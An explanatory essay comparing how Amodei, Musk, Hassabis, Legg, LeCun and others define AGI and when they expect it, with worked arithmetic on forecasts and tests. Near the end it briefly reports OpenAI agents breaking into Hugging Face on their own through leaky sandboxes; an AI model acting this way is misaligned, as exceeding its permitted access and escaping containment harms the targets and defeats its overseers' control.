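It isn't clear where AGI fits among these thresholds. In December 2025 Musk told xAI's staff that the company might need only about two years to build AGI and could even manage it in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025), whose headline is firmer than the remark. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff* explained AGI as AI that "matches or exceeds human intelligence", which doesn't specify which humans. In October 2025, Musk had given xAI's next model, Grok 5, a 10 per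 cent chance of becoming the first AGI, according to Sherwood News (2026). By March 2026 he was saying that Tesla would be one of the first companies to reach AGI.

In September 2026 Musk wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, "or maybe 2028, at the latest". He was replying to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had predicted in 2021 that almost every science would become a branch of computer science over the next 10 to 20 years. Chollet's examples included chemistry and archaeology, which both involve a lot of shaping atoms. Musk had made an exception for that kind of work three weeks earlier. He may have dropped the exception, or he may have meant only the desk work in each science.

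### The two forecasts side by side

| Part of the prediction | Amodei | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Better than Nobel winners in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of fast copies | Superhuman at digital work, or smarter than any one human, or smarter than humanity in total |
| Comparison group | The best people in each field | Unstated for digital work; otherwise any individual, or all humans added together |
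| Scope | Whatever a remote worker can do, including running machines by computer | "Anything digital" in August 2026, "all fields" in September 2026, otherwise unstated |
| Stage | The system exists, with revenue and many effects on jobs coming later | The system exists |
| Probability | "A decent chance" by about January 2028, "a very strong chance" within a few years, 90 per cent by early 2036 | "Will" by the end of 2027 for digital work, "probably" for the two forecasts of April 2024, 10 per cent for Grok 5 as the first AGI |

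The closest match is between Amodei's powerful AI and Musk's forecast about digital work. Both leave out physical labour and require AI to surpass people, and the dates are about a month apart. Musk's version is stricter about scope, because "anything" allows no exceptions while Amodei's "most relevant fields" allows several. Amodei's is stricter about quantity, since a single superhuman system would meet Musk's.

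Amodei and Musk differ most in how sure they are. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better. Suppose Amodei's "decent chance" means 40 per cent and Musk's "will" means 95 per cent. If neither system exists at the start of 2028, Amodei scores 0.16 and Musk about 0.90. If both exist, Amodei scores 0.36 and Musk almost zero. If anyone kept these scores, Musk would be taking a far bigger risk with his reputation, which a list that gives both men the same year doesn't show.

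### Amodei's record

Amodei's best-known forecast isn't due yet. "As early as 2026" can't really be proved wrong, because it gives only the earliest date. Lockwood also records a range of 2026 to 2027, which Amodei repeated in January 2025. That forecast can be proved wrong at the end of 2027.

AI has already done one of the things on his list. In November 2026 Claude, guided by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A computer has checked the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the hypothesis the most famous problem in mathematics. It also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

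This is strong evidence that Amodei was right to expect fast progress, but work in mathematics is among the easiest to verify, so the evidence supports the part of his forecast he was already surest of. It is weak evidence about progress on novels or missions to Mars, where he had some doubt.

The requirement to work alone for weeks also looks unmet. In August, OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with tasks of four to eight hours. Those are another company's models, and they have improved since, but a week is much longer than eight hours.

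Amodei also predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and that period has passed. When Patel asked him about software in February 2026, he said that this had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. That's a fair defence only if the forecast was about such places, and "90 per cent of code" sounds like a claim about programming in general. I would count the forecast as right about Anthropic and too early for the world at large, although Amodei disputes how people interpreted it.

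Amodei says that people heard his prediction about AI-written code as a claim that 90 per cent of software engineers would lose their jobs, but he calls lines of code "a very weak criterion".

The arithmetic supports him on that. Suppose an engineer spends 40 per cent of her time writing code, and AI takes over 90 per cent of the writing. She saves 36 per cent of her hours and can do about 1.6 times as much work. If AI took over 90 per cent of everything she does, including testing, setting up computers and writing memos, she could do ten times as much. Amodei expects AI to pass through these levels quickly and thinks demand for software engineers will eventually fall by 90 per cent.

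He told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is a good record for a forecast made many years ahead, but an error of that size could double the wait in a forecast of one to two years.

### Musk's record

In 2017 Musk responded to a study's forecast that AI would outperform humans at everything by 2060. He thought it would happen around 2030 to 2040. By April 2024 he expected AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and in May 2024 he answered "Next year" when a Google product manager asked how long it would be until AGI.

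With a few weeks of 2025 left, Musk told xAI's staff that AGI might come in 2026, and in January 2026 he said at Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year. He would not have predicted this again if he thought it had already happened, so we can conclude that his 2025 forecast failed without having to define "smarter".

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, accuses Musk of quietly pushing back his predicted date, this time to 2027. Marcus says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. Electrek (2026), which has tracked Musk's promises about AI and self-driving cars for years, describes a similar habit of letting one deadline pass and then promising something new.

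Mehta describes the opposite trend, a timeline that "keeps shrinking". Each description is right about a different period. Between 2017 and 2024, Musk's predicted date became at least four years earlier, and since then it has become about a year later for every year that has passed.

Marcus is slightly unfair in treating Musk's 2024 and August 2026 forecasts as the same prediction with a new date, because the first was about AI being smarter than any person and the second is about AI doing all digital work. A machine could be brilliant at mathematics and still fail to book a trip correctly. But the change doesn't help Musk much, since it makes his forecasts harder to compare.

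Musk's latest announcement makes his and Amodei's predictions even harder to compare. On 22 November 2026, after the Riemann proof, he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (GeenStijl, *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test*, he counts a proof as superintelligence because it goes beyond what humans can currently do. By that standard, a single result is enough, however narrow the system's other abilities. AlphaGo would also have qualified a decade ago, when it played Go better than any human, but hardly anyone called it superintelligent.

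Claude is far more general than AlphaGo, so Musk's claim isn't absurd. But less than three months earlier he had expected AI not to master digital work until the end of 2027, and in July he had predicted that AI would be smarter than all humans combined in about 2031. If superintelligence has already arrived, it came before both dates. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that on the same day Musk wrote that SpaceX had landed a spacecraft without AI but would be using "a lot of SI" in the future.

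## What would Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg accept as AGI?

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg helped found DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, in 2010. Hassabis runs the company, and Legg is its chief AGI scientist. Legg would call a machine AGI once it could do the thinking that people can typically do. Hassabis would also require it to do what Einstein and Mozart did. A list that gives each man one date for "AGI" can therefore make them appear to disagree more than they do.

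### Why Hassabis says "all"

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis about Altman's wish that everyone agree AGI had already been reached. "I'm sure he does wish that, but absolutely not," Hassabis replied in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He didn't want AGI to become a marketing term. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all".

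The definition in OpenAI's charter covers "most" valuable work and Amodei's covers "most relevant fields", so a system could fail at the hardest tenth of either and still qualify. Hassabis cares most about that hardest tenth. In mathematics, he wants a machine to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, so proving someone else's, even the Riemann hypothesis, would not be enough. In science, he wants a new theory of physics, which he ranks above solving a problem like protein folding, as DeepMind's AlphaFold did. In art, he wants a new genre rather than a pastiche of old ones.

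Requiring every ability also means that AGI arrives only when the last one does. Suppose AGI needs ten abilities, and each has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. But one discovery might well bring several abilities at once, which would raise the chance towards 90 per cent.

In the same interview, Hassabis added physical intelligence to the list because robots are still far from controlling their bodies as well as elite athletes do. This goes beyond his one-line definition, since athletic skill isn't obviously a cognitive capability.

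He uses the human brain as his reference because it is the only evidence we have, "maybe in the universe", that general intelligence is possible. Sandbox Labs AI's *Beyond Language Models* (2025) quotes him separating what a typical person can do from what the brain can do "as an architecture", meaning its basic design. He reserves the term AGI for a machine that matches the second. The argument is an existence proof: a human brain once produced general relativity, so a machine that can't do anything comparable must lack something that brains have. (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denies that human intelligence is general in the first place.)

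Hassabis has long admired this kind of breadth. He was an undergraduate when IBM's Deep Blue played the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and he recalls in McDowell (2026) that Kasparov impressed him more than the computer did. Kasparov could compete with Deep Blue at chess and also speak five languages, do politics and drive a car.

### Four missing abilities

In the Davos interview, Hassabis also named several things that AI still lacked. Kahn (2026) reports four of them in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, along with Hassabis's verdict that AI was "nowhere near" AGI.

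Hassabis wants AI to learn from just a few examples, as a child can learn a card game by watching a round or two.

He also wants continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. A language model can look up a fact on the web and use it in an answer, but its network doesn't change, so it may have to look up the same fact tomorrow. DeepMind's game-playing programs could build on what they already knew, but Hassabis told Kantrowitz that games are much easier than the "messy real world", and that nobody had yet solved the problem for general models. Legg has sketched one solution, in which the system would put new information in a separate store, rather like a person's memory of events, and later train some of it back into the main model.

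Long-term memory is the third gap. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers can lengthen the window, but Hassabis would prefer a system that keeps only what is important, as he says the brain does.

The last gap is in reasoning and planning, especially over long periods. Hassabis's example is a student who spends four years on a degree to have a better job ten years later. He thinks a machine would need a "world model" to plan like this, an internal picture of how things behave and what causes what. He sees DeepMind's video generators as a step towards one, because a program that produces realistic film of pouring water must have learned something about how liquids behave.

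Hassabis thinks closing these gaps will probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, though he allows that scaling up existing methods might be enough. Unlike LeCun, he is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of AGI, and he is unsure only whether they will be all of it.

These four gaps don't quite match Hassabis's definition. Nearly every adult can learn from a few examples, keep learning, remember the past year and plan for the next, but hardly any adult has invented a theory of physics. A machine that closed all four gaps might therefore think only as well as a capable office worker, which is closer to Legg's standard than to Hassabis's. But on a World Economic Forum panel the same week, Hassabis said AI also lacks the ability to come up with the right question or hypothesis, which he called "much much harder" than solving existing problems.

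### Rediscovering general relativity

Hassabis has proposed a test for that ability. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) calls it the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915.

The early cutoff matters because an ordinary language model has read many explanations of general relativity and could repeat one. A model whose training data stopped at 1911 would still have most of the ideas it needed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and two years later he realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the nineteenth century. The model would have to combine these into a theory in which mass bends space and time, and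 find the right equations. The examiners would already know the answer, which is rare for a test of invention. If a machine proposed a new theory of physics today, it might take decades to find out whether it was right.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail because it had too little training data rather than because it was unable to invent new theories. A single old paper reprinted with a modern introduction could reveal the answer. The rules would also have to limit the number of attempts, or at least require the system to choose its own best theory. Otherwise, a laboratory could run a million attempts and have its physicists pick out the one that looked like Einstein's, which would leave an important part of the work to people.

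Even a system that clearly passed the test would meet only one of Hassabis's requirements. The result would be excellent evidence of creativity in physics, but the same system might write dull music.

### Would any human qualify?

Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do everything on Hassabis's list would be a superintelligence. The objection is serious because no individual human has all human abilities. For example, no one has matched both Einstein in physics and Mozart in music. "Human-level" would be a strange name for a standard that no human has met.

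Hassabis replied that individual people have done each of these things, so none of them is beyond human intelligence. He reserves "superintelligence" for abilities that no brain could have, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging directly into weather satellites. He had given a fuller answer at Google's developer conference in May 2025, where, according to VentureBeat, he said AGI must match what the best humans in history did "with the same brain architecture", naming Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. He said he was comparing AGI with that architecture rather than with one brain.

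This answers only half of the objection. It shows that humans can have each ability, but Hassabis wants one system to have them all, and no person ever has. If the comparison is between architectures, it would be fairer to let developers train one copy of an AI design as a physicist and another as a composer, since Einstein and Mozart were separate people with the same brain architecture.

His definition may allow for this. He told Kantrowitz that a system must "potentially" be able to reach these heights in every domain, and that by "general" he means able to learn anything. On that reading, AGI would need to be able to become either Einstein or Mozart, but wouldn't have to be both at once. That standard is more reasonable but much harder to test, because a failure could always mean that the system hadn't been taught the right things.

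### Legg's three steps

Legg avoids most of this problem by splitting AGI in two. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an interview by the mathematician Hannah Fry, he describes three steps.

Legg calls an artificial agent *minimal AGI* if it can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. He thinks a lower standard would include machines that fail at things we expect of almost anyone, and a higher one would exclude many people, even though he assumes that people have general intelligence.

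*Full AGI* covers everything human minds can do, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Legg separates it from minimal AGI because building a machine with typical abilities doesn't mean we know how to produce extraordinary ones.

*Superintelligence* goes far beyond what humans can do. Legg has tried several times to define it precisely, but each definition had a significant problem. He is still confident that superintelligence is possible. The brain runs on about 20 watts and its signals travel at about 30 metres a second, whereas a data centre can use 200 megawatts and send signals at the speed of light, both about ten million times higher. Extra power doesn't make a machine intelligent by itself, but differences this large make it unlikely that the brain is the most intelligent system possible.

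Legg also proposes a two-stage test for minimal AGI. The AI first attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and it fails if it does worse than that on any of them. A team then spends a month or two looking for another thinking task that people can typically do and the AI can't. The team may look inside the system and try anything it likes. If it finds no such task, Legg would say that for most practical purposes minimal AGI has arrived.

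AI would not have met this standard in December 2025. Legg said it still had trouble counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram, and judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away. It was also poor at learning new skills over a long period, which anyone starting a job has to do.

The first stage is stricter than it sounds, because a system that fails a single task fails the whole stage. DeepMind's own "Levels of AGI" grid requires success on only most tasks. If Legg's collection had 1,000 tasks, 999 in 1,000 adults could do each one, and success on each task were independent of the others, only about 37 per cent of adults would pass them all. Real abilities are correlated, so more people would pass. But matching typical performance on every task is still a higher standard than matching a typical person, so the objection to Hassabis's definition applies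 to Legg's in a milder form.

### How the dates fit together

Legg told Fry that people often say AGI is three, 15 or 20 years away, and that when he talks to them he finds they are using different definitions. Sometimes he agrees with them about what will happen. He suspects he should have defined the term when he proposed it, although at the time he was naming a field of study, not a kind of machine.

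In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, which is about 2031 to 2034. In January 2026 Hassabis stood by an earlier estimate of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He also told Kantrowitz that it was five to ten years away, or about 2031 to 2036.

Hassabis's two statements don't quite agree, since he gives an even chance of AGI by the end of 2030 but his range starts in 2031. But a list that recorded "Legg, 2028" and "Hassabis, 2031 to 2036" would show a gap of at least three years, nearly all of it due to their different definitions. Legg's range for full AGI, which resembles Hassabis's AGI, lies entirely inside Hassabis's range.

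The two extra years at the end of Hassabis's range might allow time for physical intelligence, which Legg's scale leaves out. Legg expects robots to lag behind software. Even once a robot can do a plumber's job, he thinks the robot will take quite a while to become as cheap as a plumber.

Hassabis has brought his date forward since then. At Stanford in May 2026 he said AGI was only a few years away, perhaps in 2030 "plus or minus a year". In July he called for urgent action on safeguards in the "precious window before AGI arrives", as reported in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. By October his estimate was two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told The Wall Street Journal, according to Kanchwala.

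Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from October 2026 means late 2028 to late 2029, which is close to Legg's date for *minimal* AGI. If both forecasts are right, AI will go from the level of a typical person to the level of Einstein in about a year, instead of the three to six years Legg expected. Their definitions can't explain this difference, because Hassabis has the stricter standard but now the earlier date. Either he expects faster progress than Legg did in December 2025, or he is using his definition more loosely than he did in January. Legg also made his forecast before a year of rapid progress, and he may have good reason to shorten it.

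### How steady have they been?

Legg's forecast is older than DeepMind. In a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), he wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for ten years, and that sceptics would deny it when it happened. When he tried to be more exact, his most likely year was still 2025, his average was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident of a date between 2018 and 2036.

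He now cites that post as proof that he has long given even odds of AGI by 2028. But 2028 was his mean, which a small chance of very late dates pulls upwards, so his median in 2009 was probably 2026 or 2027. In 2011 he did give 2028 as his median. On a podcast in 2022 he said "2030-ish", according to the excerpts in *DeepMind* (2022), and a year later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he again said around 2028. All of these dates fall within about four years of each other.

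In a comment on the 2009 post, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90 per cent confident in such a narrow window when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that his sample was probably biased.

A forecast can also change too little. Hassabis said at Stanford that how well transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) handle language was probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years. If it also surprised Legg, we might have expected him to change his date. He may simply have been right for partly the wrong reasons.

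The meaning of his forecast may have changed too. In 2009 he was predicting "roughly human level AGI", which he didn't define, and he now gives the same date for minimal AGI. If he originally meant something closer to full AGI, his forecast for it has slipped by three to six years.

Hassabis's prediction has changed much more. In March 2022 he said he wouldn't be very surprised by AGI "in the next decade or two". In May 2023 he thought it could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", according to Fortune (2023). In 2025 he told TIME that it was five to ten years away. He gave the same range in January 2026, which moved his predicted date slightly later.

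The middle of his range was 2037 in March 2022, mid-2033 in January 2026 and spring 2029 in October 2026. It moved almost four years earlier over the first four years, then another four in nine months. This year's change looks smaller when compared with the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance, the end of the decade, which was already earlier than the middle of his January range.

Hassabis has moved his predicted date earlier without lowering his standard for AGI, unlike Altman. In 2022 he said that a machine would show signs of being on the way to AGI if it produced a new scientific theory that held up, or chose its own problem to solve. By 2026 he was treating original theories as a requirement. A stricter standard should have made his date later, so his beliefs about the technology must have changed a good deal. At Stanford he explained that AI agents had become useful in people's work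 this year, and that several developments he had expected later were coming together. Kanchwala's report of his October forecast gives no percentage, so "two to three years" could be his median or a more hopeful estimate.

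## Why do Yann LeCun and other sceptics expect a longer wait?

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In November 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Kahn reports that LeCun told an audience at Davos he left partly because Meta had decided to commit entirely to large language models.

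LeCun says human intelligence isn't general, so "AGI" is a bad name for the goal. He also says language models will never reach human level, however large they get. Only the claim about language models has much bearing on the date, since someone could give up the word "AGI" and still expect human-level machines next year.

Many academics shared his doubts about the technology, at least until recently. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reports that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates nearly all the results of 2026. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Barfield that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies using them, which would make academics seem more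 pessimistic than people at those companies whether or not the methods can produce AGI.

### Is human intelligence general?

LeCun argues that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and that our intelligence seems general to us only because we don't notice what we can't do. His favourite example is chess. He says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that if we had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at the game.

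In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well at every possible task. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. In theory, then, it can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

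LeCun and three colleagues answered at more length in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They object that nobody has unlimited time and memory. Within their real limits, people can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

A rule that turns the answers to three yes-or-no questions into a yes-or-no verdict has to cover eight combinations of answers, so there are 256 (2⁸) possible rules. With 20 questions there are about a million combinations, and the number of possible rules has more than 300,000 digits. No brain could learn more than a tiny fraction of them. However, almost all of those rules are lists of verdicts with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn. LeCun is right about the mathematics, but it hardly affects what people want from AGI, as Hassabis argues.

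LeCun said during the exchange that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He says there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

### What he would aim for instead

LeCun used the name "advanced machine intelligence" (AMI) at Meta before he gave it to his company. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he points out that the initials spell the French word for "friend". He uses the term for the kind of intelligence that people and animals have, including an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan. A robot as clever as a cat would qualify as AMI but not as AGI, so a predicted date for one can't be used to date the other. He calls a machine with all human capabilities "human-level AI".

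Goldfeder and colleagues propose a third goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can *adapt* to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that humans can't. The measure is how fast it learns. Suppose one system can do 1,000 tasks but needs a year to learn another, while a second can do only ten but learns a new one every day. The first would do better on a checklist of skills, but the second is closer to SAI.

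The paper argues that a goal should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and rejects existing definitions of AGI for failing at least one of these requirements. Hassabis's definition is inconsistent by this standard because it treats human abilities as general, and OpenAI's is impossible to assess because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing.

SAI has some of the same problems. The paper's abstract limits it to "anything important that we can do", but the formal definition covers "any task", and the paper doesn't specify which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count. A tester would still have to choose which tasks to use to measure how fast a system learns. SAI is also no easier to reach, since a machine that could learn to beat people at everything would presumably meet Hassabis's standard for AGI too.

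The main practical difference is that SAI doesn't have to be one generalist. One AI could work out how proteins fold and another could do the laundry. This would avoid the objection to Hassabis's standard that no one person has been both Einstein and Mozart. The paper also predicts that specialists will beat generalists that have the same resources. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts against that prediction, because it came from Claude, a general-purpose model. But the prediction is hard to refute, because the paper allows that a general model may develop specialised parts inside itself.

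### What he thinks language models lack

LeCun often makes his case by comparing the text used to train a large language model with what a small child sees. In *World Models* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, he estimates that a model trains on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three bytes each, that is about 90 trillion bytes, which a person would need 400,000 years to read. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves have some two million fibres, each carrying about a byte a second, so the child has taken in roughly 110 trillion bytes through the eyes alone. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. He made the same argument in a recent interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

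The calculation is less persuasive than it looks, because the number of bytes someone receives doesn't determine how much they learn. By this count, an hour facing a blank wall delivers as many bytes as an hour watching someone cook. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still grow up intelligent. They can touch and hear, so their development doesn't prove that text is enough, but it suggests that the quantity of visual data isn't what matters. Besides, the leading models no longer train only on text.

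LeCun has a better argument against simply adding video. A language model can give every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, because the vocabulary is finite and fairly small. Video has too many possible frames for this. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number more than 3,000 digits long. Most of the detail in the next frame also can't be predicted from earlier frames. Developers have tried cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, but LeCun told Manyika that "it doesn't work that well."

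Hassabis thinks that DeepMind's video generators are a step towards a world model, whereas LeCun says a world model should not be a video generator.

LeCun also criticises planning in agents built on language models, which he says go straight from a situation to an action with no way of predicting what the action will do. He wants AI to have persistent memory of facts, the current task, past events and how to do things. Hassabis also named gaps in planning and long-term memory, but he expects language models to be a key part of AGI, while LeCun tells young researchers who want human-level AI not to work on them.

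But LeCun concedes to Manyika that some newer systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best. He calls this a very primitive form of the search he has in mind, and says that such systems are "no longer pure LLMs". If a company reaches human level with a system like that sooner than he expects, his forecast will be wrong even though he was right about pure language models.

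### The machine he wants to build

In LeCun's design, one part of the system turns data from its cameras and other sensors into a compact description of the current situation. The world model uses that description to predict the situation that would follow an imagined action. By repeating this, the system can try out a sequence of actions without moving. It scores each sequence by how close it ends to the goal, with penalties for breaking safety rules, and searches for the one with the best score.

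A long plan needs several levels. LeCun uses the example of travelling to Paris from his office at New York University. At the top level, the plan is only to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal at the next level, where the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi. This continues through lower levels until the plan specifies the movements of his legs. Predictions at the top level can reach further ahead because they leave out most of the detail.

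His method for training the world model is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. Suppose a video shows someone dropping a glass on a stone floor. A program that has to predict every pixel must work out where each splinter will land, which is hopeless. A JEPA turns the earlier and later parts of the video into abstract descriptions, and learns to predict the later description from the earlier one. It can leave out where the splinters land and still predict that the glass will be in pieces.

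This creates a danger that researchers call collapse. If the system gives every video the same description, its predictions will always be right, but it will have learned nothing. Developers therefore train it to keep as much information as possible in the descriptions while keeping its prediction errors small.

JEPAs are improving quickly from a low level. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports a version that succeeded on 46.2 per cent of long visual planning tasks, up from 10.9 per cent for earlier JEPAs. On tasks that involve touching and moving objects, the rate rose from 28.6 to 89.7 per cent. The system still fails at more than half of the long tasks, and LeCun wants a machine that can clear a dinner table it has never seen.

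AMI Labs says it is building systems that understand the real world, remember, reason, plan and stay under control. LeCun's slides suggest industrial uses, such as learning to predict how a jet engine will behave from its thousand or more sensors. FutureSearch, which forecasts the prospects of AI start-ups, says that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and that LeCun has indicated it may have no product for about five years. FutureSearch expects a first public release sooner, around March 2028, but gives world models only a 21 per cent chance of beating the best language models on a real benchmark by 2028. Begeek's *World models* (2026) found that some partners and suppliers of such companies don't know exactly what the companies are working on.

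### When he expects human-level AI

LeCun's dates are closer to other people's than his tone suggests. According to The Decoder, he said around the end of 2023 that human-level AI was "clearly not" coming in the next five years, which rules out anything before late 2028. In October 2024 he wrote on X that it would take several years, if not a decade. He added that this agreed with Altman's "few thousand days" for superintelligence, but that it could easily take much longer. Together these remarks suggest a date between about 2029 and 2034, with a substantial chance of a later one.

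In January 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, or about 2031 to 2036. His range overlaps with LeCun's from 2031 to 2034, so the two men were predicting human-level machines at around the same time, even though they had argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Their definitions are also fairly close, because LeCun's human-level AI needs all human capabilities and Hassabis added physical intelligence to his list of requirements.

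By October, Hassabis had changed his estimate to two or three years, which overlaps only with the very start of LeCun's range. That month, LeCun still told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would not come from language models.

LeCun's disagreement with Dario Amodei is partly about scope. LeCun's usual evidence is that we have no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, even though a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Amodei's "powerful AI" doesn't need to do housework or drive, so it could exist in 2028 even if machines still can't do either. But the two would disagree under any definition, because LeCun also thinks that anyone who expects AGI in a year or two is "completely delusional", while Amodei believes AI will soon outdo Nobel laureates at their own work.

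### What he said language models could not do

LeCun's most famous prediction about language models failed within a year. In January 2022, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because no text explains something so obvious. ChatGPT, released that November, could answer such questions because the knowledge was spread across many written descriptions of people moving furniture.

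The Decoder reports his complaint that language models that learn "A is B" can't infer that B is A. He was partly right. Researchers showed in 2023 that a model trained on the name of an actor's mother often couldn't name her son when given only the mother's name. That was a weakness in how models store facts. But the same models could easily make the inference when the fact was in the question, so it's wrong to say that they didn't understand it.

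In his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) says that language models have no common sense, no memory and "can't plan their answer". The claim about memory has held up best, since Hassabis still listed long-term memory as a gap two years later. The claim about planning is doubtful. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined Claude's internal computations while it wrote rhyming verse and found that it had often chosen the rhyme before starting the line.

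In the same lecture, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect long answers to be wrong. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and a 10,000-token answer about one in 22,000. Goldfeder and colleagues still used this argument in February 2026.

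The formula is correct only if the model can never recover from a mistake. An agent recovers when, for example, its program crashes and it rewrites the faulty line. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its agents could do some research jobs that would take a skilled person several days, which would be almost impossible if every early mistake ruined the whole job.

In Seoul, LeCun said that language models do well in mathematics and programming because the sequences are predictable, and that most of the real world isn't, according to IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He had also pointed out to Manyika that a computer can run a program or check a proof, so a system can grade its own work. This is a good explanation of why progress came first in those fields, and Amodei would agree with much of it.

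It is a weaker explanation of the Riemann proof, which came six weeks after the Seoul speech. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof since 1859, so it can't have been very predictable. The proof also fits LeCun's description of intelligence rather well. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he borrows the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that intelligence lies less in what people know than in how they act when what they know isn't enough. LeCun could reply that he means solving new problems with little or no training, and that Claude had an enormous amount of training in mathematics.

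He was also unmoved when OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face by themselves in July. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky. That may be a good answer to people who fear rebellious machines, but it doesn't explain how the agents completed a series of steps that depend on one another if, as LeCun claims in his slides, agents of this kind can't foresee the effects of their actions.

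His claims about the physical world have held up much better. In April 2026 he was asking for a household robot and a fully self-driving car, and in October he could still point out that neither existed.

### Karpathy, Sutskever and Marcus

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. This definition is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter because it covers any such task, but looser because the system only has to match people. He said that the agents of the time couldn't remember what people told them and weren't good enough at using a computer. He had also learned from self-driving that going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability took about as much work as getting to 90, and that reaching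 99.9 took as much again.

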